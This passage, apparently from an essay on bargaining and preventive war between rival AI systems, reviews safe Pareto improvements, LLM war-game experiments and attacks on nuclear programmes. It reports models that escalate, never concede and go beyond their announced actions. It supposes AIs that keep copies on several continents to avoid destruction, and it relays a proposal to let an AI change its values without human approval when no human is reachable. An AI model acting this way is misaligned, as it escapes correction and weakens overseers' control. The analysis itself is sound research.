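| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, so the players have the same reasons as before to dare or swerve. If they choose as they would have in the original game, neither can be worse off.

To carry this out, the players first commit to what they will do for each combination of tokens, such as words on a piece of paper, and then each chooses a token. If both write "dare", they draw lots and actually collide five times in twelve. The other gains come from the second player's option to concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this for itself, but if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes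 completely and the first pays it 3, so they end up with 5 and 3.

The earlier fight-or-concede game has no unused value of this kind. When only one side concedes, the payoffs of 0.7 and 0.3 add up to the whole prize, so neither can rise unless the other falls. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that the players can often get around this by selling an outsider a contract that depends on which tokens they choose.

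In the fight-or-concede game, for example, the contract could pay the outsider 0.6 if both systems choose "fight". With the mixed strategies found earlier, both do so four times in nine, so the contract is worth about 0.27. The two systems share this price, which gives each an extra 0.13 whatever happens. If both choose "fight", they settle peacefully, each keeps the 0.2 it would have got from a war, and they pay the outsider the remaining 0.6. The outsider has to trust both systems to pay, and it profits if they choose "fight", so it would have a reason to provoke conflict between them.

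### When a fallback protects both sides

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead use programs that renegotiate when their demands conflict. Each program first works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If that outcome would be wasteful, each proposes one that is better for both, and they carry it out if their proposals match. Otherwise they follow their original plans.

In the paper's example, two AI assistants must agree on a meeting time. One time gives their employers payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives 1 and 3, and a third gives 1 and 1. If they insist on different times, there is no meeting and both employers get 0. By renegotiating, the assistants could settle on the third time without agreeing on whose favourite was fairer.

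The assistants could still fail by proposing different replacements. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program offer a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other side's program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap. They show that, under certain conditions, each side does at least as well by using a program that guarantees both sides no less than they would get by conceding fully to the other. In the meeting example, that minimum is a payoff of 1 each. The guarantee works because a side can offer its opponent a fallback that is no better for the opponent than conceding would have been, so the opponent has no reason to provoke a conflict to get it.

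The conditions are demanding. The two sides have to know each other's payoffs, read each other's code and choose their programs at the same time. Each must also be certain that the other will not treat it more harshly because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk questions this last condition, because a system that refused to renegotiate might bargain more aggressively against one that was willing to.

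The guarantee helps only when war is worse than full concession. Suppose a system gets 0 from full concession but expects 0.2 from a war. A promise that it will do no worse than conceding then does not help it. The guarantee would matter in a case like Torges's example of a nuclear war that both governments would consider worse than surrender.

The fallback would also help in the fight-or-concede game, where it would raise each side's war payoff from 0.2 to 0.3. If each system still fought with probability 2/3, its expected payoff would be about 0.41 instead of 0.37.

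However, the two systems may change their behavior once the fallback is in place. A system that fights then gets 0.3 if its opponent fights and 0.7 if its opponent concedes. A system that concedes gets 0.3 and 0.5 in the same cases, so fighting is never worse than conceding. If both systems therefore always fight, each gets only 0.3, less than the 0.37 it expected without the fallback.

The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It expects AI systems to join such arrangements only if doing so will not lead their opponents to demand more. It considers the exact conditions an open question.

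Surrogate goals are another way to keep the demands the same while reducing the damage. Suppose the holder threatens to destroy a data centre unless the rival gives up part of the prize. The rival could modify itself to fear a harmless act, such as running a simulation of clouds, exactly as much as it fears losing the data centre. The holder can then threaten the harmless act instead and expect the same concession. If the rival refuses and the holder carries out the threat, the data centre survives. The holder has a reason to switch as long as the harmless threat is slightly easier for it to carry out.

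This works only if the rival is as likely to give in to the harmless threat as to the real one. The order of commitments probably matters too. If a system decides how to respond to threats before it adopts a surrogate goal, it does not yet care about the harmless act when it decides. Its opponent may suspect it of taking a harder line because it has nothing to lose.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help, but worries that the AIs or their developers could rule these out by mistake. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for when the AI cannot reach any human.

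## Evidence from AI experiments and from states

The closest evidence on conflict between AI systems comes from experiments that place language models in imaginary conflicts, and from states that saw a rival acquiring a powerful weapon. The experiments use real AI systems but leave out most of what makes the bargaining problem hard. States have faced the whole problem, but they differ from AI systems in what they can lose and how they decide.

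### Language models choosing whether to attack

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had four language models (OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini) play 320 short games. In each period, every player attacks or does nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The prompt ranks the outcomes without giving numbers. The best is attacking a player that does nothing, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and doing nothing while the other side attacks. The earlier example of a surprise attack, with its 0.55 to 0.45 split, has the same ranking.

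In the basic version, two players don't know how many periods the game will last. Chupilkin then changed one feature at a time, by adding a third player, telling the players that the game would last exactly ten periods, or letting them send each other messages. Each model played each version 20 times, for a total of 80 games per version.

| Version | Games ending in war | Players that attacked | Wars that began in the first period |
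|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 49% | 51 of 52 |
| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% | 62% | 59 of 65 |
| Two players, known length | 100% | 83% | 60 of 80 |
| Two players, unknown length, messages | 42.5% | 26% | 33 of 34 |

Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 26 points. Part of the increase came from having one more potential attacker, which would have raised the war rate to about 71% if every player had stayed as likely to attack as before and chosen independently. The remaining ten points or so came from players becoming more likely to attack. Much of that came from Sonnet, which never attacked in the basic version but fought in 30% of its three-player games.

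Announcing the game's length led to war every time, although no version could last more than ten periods. Players often reasoned backwards. Nobody can punish an attack in the last period, so both sides should attack then, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. The approach of a tipping technology might have a similar effect if both systems knew the date after which one of them could no longer retaliate. Chupilkin's game doesn't test this, because neither player ever grows stronger.

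Allowing messages reduced the war rate by 22.5 percentage points, but probably not because the players persuaded each other. The whole reduction came in the first period, when the number of wars fell from 51 to 33, and players could not read their opponent's messages until the second. The models may have expected talking to help, or the mention of messages in the prompt may have made the game seem more cooperative. Messages could prevent few wars after the first period, because pairs that had stayed at peace until then rarely fought later. Only one of 29 such pairs did so without messages, and one of 47 with them.

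Some GPT-5 players proposed a rule that anyone planning to attack announce it one period ahead. The rule would have removed the advantage of surprise, but nothing enforced it. In other games, GPT-5 announced that attacking was the better choice and attacked at once.

The models also differed widely. Across all four versions, GPT-5's games ended in war 96.3% of the time and Sonnet's 32.5%, so the 65% figure for the basic version depends heavily on which models Chupilkin included. The direction of the effects is more reliable, since no model became more peaceful when the game had a third player or a known end, or more warlike when players could send messages.

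### A nuclear crisis in which no model conceded

In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models could make concessions, whereas Chupilkin's players could only attack or do nothing. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear attack. Eight were concessions, the mildest of which was only a symbolic gesture of restraint.

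No model chose any of the eight options for conceding. The most accommodating action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. At least one side used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games.

This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that a side facing defeat will concede, because the game offered almost nothing in return for conceding. Each turn, territory moved towards the side that had taken the more aggressive action, and a large enough lead won the game, so surrendering meant losing. Neither side could offer a share of the territory in a binding settlement, so there was no equivalent of the 0.1 or 0.2 that the rival keeps in the earlier examples. In the bargaining model, too, a rival that expects to keep nothing has little reason to surrender.

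The scenario descriptions also discouraged conceding. In one, allies would defect if the leader backed down. In another, whoever held more territory after 15 turns would win an entire mineral concession. In a third, defeat could mean prison or execution for the country's leaders.

Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they may treat any concession as disastrous for their reputation. The experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of its own rules and prompts. The absence of even symbolic concessions is still striking. In one game between two copies of GPT-5.2, one side slowly lost territory for 40 turns without conceding or going beyond hints at nuclear weapons.

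GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. Its most extreme action was typically moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in the open-ended games, and threatening the opponent's cities in the games with a deadline. This resembles the behaviour of a rival that gambles because waiting would guarantee defeat. However, the games with a deadline also had different stories, including an expected nuclear strike and a threat to the government's survival. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

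Two of the scenarios described one state as rising and the other as declining. In every game that used them, Payne found models reasoning about the need to act before the balance of power shifted. The shift existed only in the description, because the two states had the same military profiles as in the other scenarios. These games show that models can produce the argument for preventive attack when a prompt suggests it. They don't show whether models would attack when their chance of winning was really about to fall, or hold back when it wasn't.

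The results on threats and promises are easier to interpret. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of the 268 nuclear threats, deployments and attacks. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of cases when the stakes were low, but went further than it had announced in 70% of its mid-level actions. An opponent that judged Claude's reliability from small promises would have trusted it too much in a serious crisis. This suggests that k, the probability that a side keeps its promise, may fall just when the promise becomes valuable. Three sides reached all-out nuclear war, two of them after simulated accidents in which the model's choice was randomly replaced with a more extreme one.

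### How far role-play can be trusted

The two experiments produced conflicting results about which models are aggressive. Sonnet was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games, but in Payne's, Claude Sonnet 4 used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games. GPT-5 almost always went to war in the first experiment, while GPT-5.2 was so passive without a deadline in the second that its opponents exploited it. Differences between model versions may explain part of the reversal, but the prompts and rules differed much more, so neither experiment supports a general claim that a particular company's models are peaceful or warlike.

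Prompt wording is a particular problem. Chupilkin tested several models but only one wording of each version of the game. He argues that no one can sample from all possible prompts, and that what matters is whether the effects are stable within one design. That is a reasonable defence of his comparison between two and three players, but a weaker one of the 65% war rate, which might change if the prompt called the two actions something other than "attack" and "do nothing". Payne cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

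The models' training data probably also included the theory. Payne notes that it contains a large literature on Cold War strategy, and Gemini named backward induction before using it. When a model reproduces a textbook prediction, it may be repeating the textbook rather than independently confirming the prediction. The written reasoning that accompanies a choice may also repeat the textbook, and Chupilkin warns against treating it as a direct view of how the model decides.

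Finally, the models had nothing at stake. No player lost hardware or failed to achieve a goal it would have pursued outside the game. A system that controlled its own data centres and wanted to keep running might be more cautious or more desperate.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) comes closer to the bargaining problem. It has language models divide the gains from trade between a buyer and a supplier when one side has private information, and compares the results with a calculated equilibrium. It varies who makes the first offer and how patient the two sides are, both of which matter in the earlier models. But the experiment is about commerce and doesn't test threats of force. The paper also warns that the shares the models obtained reflect the prompts they all received, not a natural style of bargaining.

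A direct test of the theory would combine features that appear separately in these experiments. Two models could play the two-round example, with the holder's chance of winning actually rising in some games, for instance from 0.4 to 0.95, and staying at 0.4 in others. The models would need to be able to offer each other shares as well as fight. If the rival attacked much more often when the holder's odds were about to rise, and this held across different wordings, that would be evidence about preventive attack.

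### Expected shifts in power between states

Researchers have tested the prediction statistically for states. This is difficult because preventive attacks depend on what leaders expect, while most data on military power describe what countries already have. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) therefore builds a statistical model to forecast each state's future power. It finds that when one state in a pair has a rising expected future chance of winning a war, the other becomes more likely to start a war against it.

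The study's main result, that more expected growth goes with more risk, supports the direction of the theory but not its exact condition. Powell's version predicts war only when the shift in power is large compared with what fighting would destroy. A statistical model's forecast may also differ from what leaders believed at the time.

Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, finds that an expected shift in power is more likely to lead to preventive conflict when the two sides start out very unequal, and that the moment when a rising state is about to overtake the leading one is not especially dangerous. An older view holds that the risk peaks at that moment. Schub argues that a smaller shift is enough to make bargaining fail when the declining side is much stronger, partly because the losses from war depend on the initial balance of power.

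Under Powell's condition for a long future, if a war between equals would destroy 20% of what they dispute, a rising side can gain up to 0.25 in its chance of winning without provoking an attack. If crushing a weak opponent would destroy only 2%, a gain of just over 0.02 is enough to provoke one. A holder that starts far behind its rival might therefore be in the most danger when its technology has only begun to make a difference. If this pattern carries over to AI systems, being obviously weaker would not protect a system with a promising research project.

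### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are the closest historical parallel to a technology that would tip the balance of power and that one side does not yet have. The state building them corresponds to the AI system that holds the technology, and a hostile neighbour corresponds to its rival. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

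Most of these attacks happened during wars already under way. British commandos and Allied aircraft attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iran and Iraq bombed each other's reactors in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi sites in 1991. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two peacetime strikes up to that time, both by Israel, against Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

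States considered attacking nuclear programs far more often than they attacked them, and the side that expected to lose power usually accepted the change. President Kennedy looked at options for destroying China's nuclear facilities, including the use of tactical nuclear weapons. Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. The Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. China, Pakistan and South Africa all went on to build nuclear weapons.

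This may be because a small nuclear arsenal shifts power less than the tipping technology in the earlier examples. Such an arsenal can deter an invasion, but it rarely lets its owner take what it wants from others. A rival has much less reason to attack if it expects its position to get somewhat worse than if it expects to lose everything.

When states attack, fear of the other side's intentions seems to matter more than expected losses. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, analysed every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked or seriously considered attacking another state's nuclear program. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation did not explain which states held back. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Individual cases are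 less clear-cut. Fuhrmann reports that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean sites partly because of the likely military losses, and that Indian officials worried about condemnation.

The chance of success also affects whether states attack. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one main facility, so a single raid could delay the whole programme. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than press reports suggested, because Iran's facilities were spread out and possibly hidden and it had never fought a direct war with Israel. Dispersal made an attack harder but did not prevent one. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the year after Iran and Israel had begun attacking each other's territory directly.

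Inspection did not always protect a programme from attack either. The reactor that Israel destroyed in 1981 was officially civilian and under international safeguards. An AI system that let its rival inspect its research might still be attacked if the research also had military uses.

The historical count of strikes probably understates how much the threat of attack affects behaviour, because a state that expects a visible project to provoke an attack may never start it. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* adds that, when projects can be hidden, attacks on states that are not arming at all become more likely as preventive attacks become more effective. The American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003 is an example, since inspectors afterwards found none of the active weapons programmes that the invasion's supporters had feared.

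### The American nuclear monopoly

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union before losing this advantage, and the Soviet Union did not make large concessions. The Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe and even blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Under the theory, either an attack or large concessions might be expected when the holder's technology already works and its rival is trying to catch up.

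The bargaining model can account for this if the bomb shifted power less than the word "monopoly" suggests. The United States had few bombs in those years, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Suppose, for illustration, that the monopoly gave the United States a 0.7 chance of winning a war, and that this chance would fall to 0.5 once the Soviet Union had the bomb. By Powell's condition, the United States would attack only if a war would destroy less than about 17% of what the two sides disputed. A new war in Europe could easily have destroyed more.

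Timing probably mattered as well, because American intelligence thought 1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, and the United States seemed to have more time to act than it did. Many Americans would also have considered an unprovoked nuclear attack monstrous. One case can't show which of these reasons was decisive, and it gives little support to a theory that can explain the outcome in so many ways.

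The lack of a Soviet surrender is easier to explain. The United States never threatened the Soviet Union with war if it refused to surrender, and Soviet leaders expected to have their own bomb soon. A rival that is catching up has a reason to hold out, because any concession it makes now reflects a weakness that will soon disappear.

Later crises offer more evidence on whether a technological lead brings concessions. CNAS (2014), a Washington research organisation, discussed two statistical studies. Sechser and Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats between 1918 and 2001 that demanded a change in the other side's behaviour, and found that nuclear weapons did not make such demands more successful. Kroenig studied crises between nuclear states and found that the side with the larger arsenal tended to win. Both may be right, because the studies cover different cases. A state may doubt that its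 opponent would use nuclear weapons over a modest demand, even if it is certain that the weapons would work.

States without nuclear weapons have also gone to war with states that had them. *Counting Wars in Nuclear Monopoly* lists these conflicts and finds that the overall balance of power favoured the nuclear side. The non-nuclear states did not concede, even though they were weaker overall and lacked the most destructive technology of the time. This suggests caution about applying the simple game at p = 0.9, in which the rival always gives way, to AI systems. The rival gives way in that game only if it believes that the holder will use its technology and can do so without suffering heavy losses.

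### Would states attack an AI project?

Researchers disagree about whether a state would attack another's AI project before it succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, its competitors would sabotage the project. They could use methods ranging from cyberattacks to bombing data centres. The paper hopes the threat of sabotage will deter any state from trying to dominate the others, as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters nuclear attacks. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states race because they believe superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and that this belief makes the race dangerous because it gives the losers a strong reason to fight before anyone wins.

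Sabotage could in principle replace a war. In the two-round example, the rival expects a payoff of 1.15 from an all-out attack. It could instead accept the whole first prize and sabotage the project. Sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 0.05 and, if it works, keeps the holder's chance of winning at 0.4. If the holder doesn't retaliate, this is better for the rival than war as long as the sabotage has at least a 36% chance of working. But the holder may respond by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a strategy that relies on threats of preventive war and favors mutual restraint, reassurance and measures that help states withstand AI-enabled attacks. Patell and Guest's proposals for proving restraint are part of the same approach.

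In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the conditions that push states towards preventive attack and how these apply to artificial general intelligence. They consider such an attack unlikely. The nuclear record gives this view some support, since states usually backed away from strikes they had seriously considered.

Nuclear weapons are another reason for doubt. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable all of a major power's nuclear weapons before that power noticed. The major power can keep its command systems off any network, and an attack on the weapons would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. A state that can still retaliate has less to fear from falling behind in AI, and less reason to start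 a war over it. The paper also discusses a sudden leap that catches a competitor unprepared, but says this would be surprising given how steadily AI has progressed.

The disagreement is therefore partly about how large the shift in power would be. The argument of Hendrycks and his co-authors would be hard to reject if AI gave one state lasting control over all the others. But if nuclear arsenals still protected the loser, the stakes would be more like those of earlier nuclear programmes.

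Not all of these reasons would apply to AI systems acting for themselves.

| Consideration | For states | For AI systems acting for themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The leader may dominate permanently | A motive for attack if governments believe it | The same motive, and perhaps stronger in a system that plans far ahead |
| The loser can still retaliate | Nuclear arsenals limit what the loser has to fear | Applies only if the losing system has weapons that would survive an attack |
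| An attack kills people and brings condemnation | Sometimes restrains governments | Restrains a system only if its goals or its need for human help make it care |
| An attack may only delay the project | Reduces the gain from attacking | Reduces it further if the holder keeps copies in many places |
| Progress may be hidden | Weakens deterrence and encourages attacks on suspicion | The same, especially if advances need no new hardware |

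The reasons for expecting states to hold back are the least applicable to AI systems. They depend largely on nuclear arsenals, casualties and international opinion, and two rival AI systems might have no equivalent of these. The main exception is the holder's ability to copy itself. A holder running in a single data centre would be as exposed as Iraq was in 1981, while one with working copies on several continents would be harder to stop than Iran's dispersed programme. But if the technology needed a very large data centre to run, the rival could still find and destroy it.
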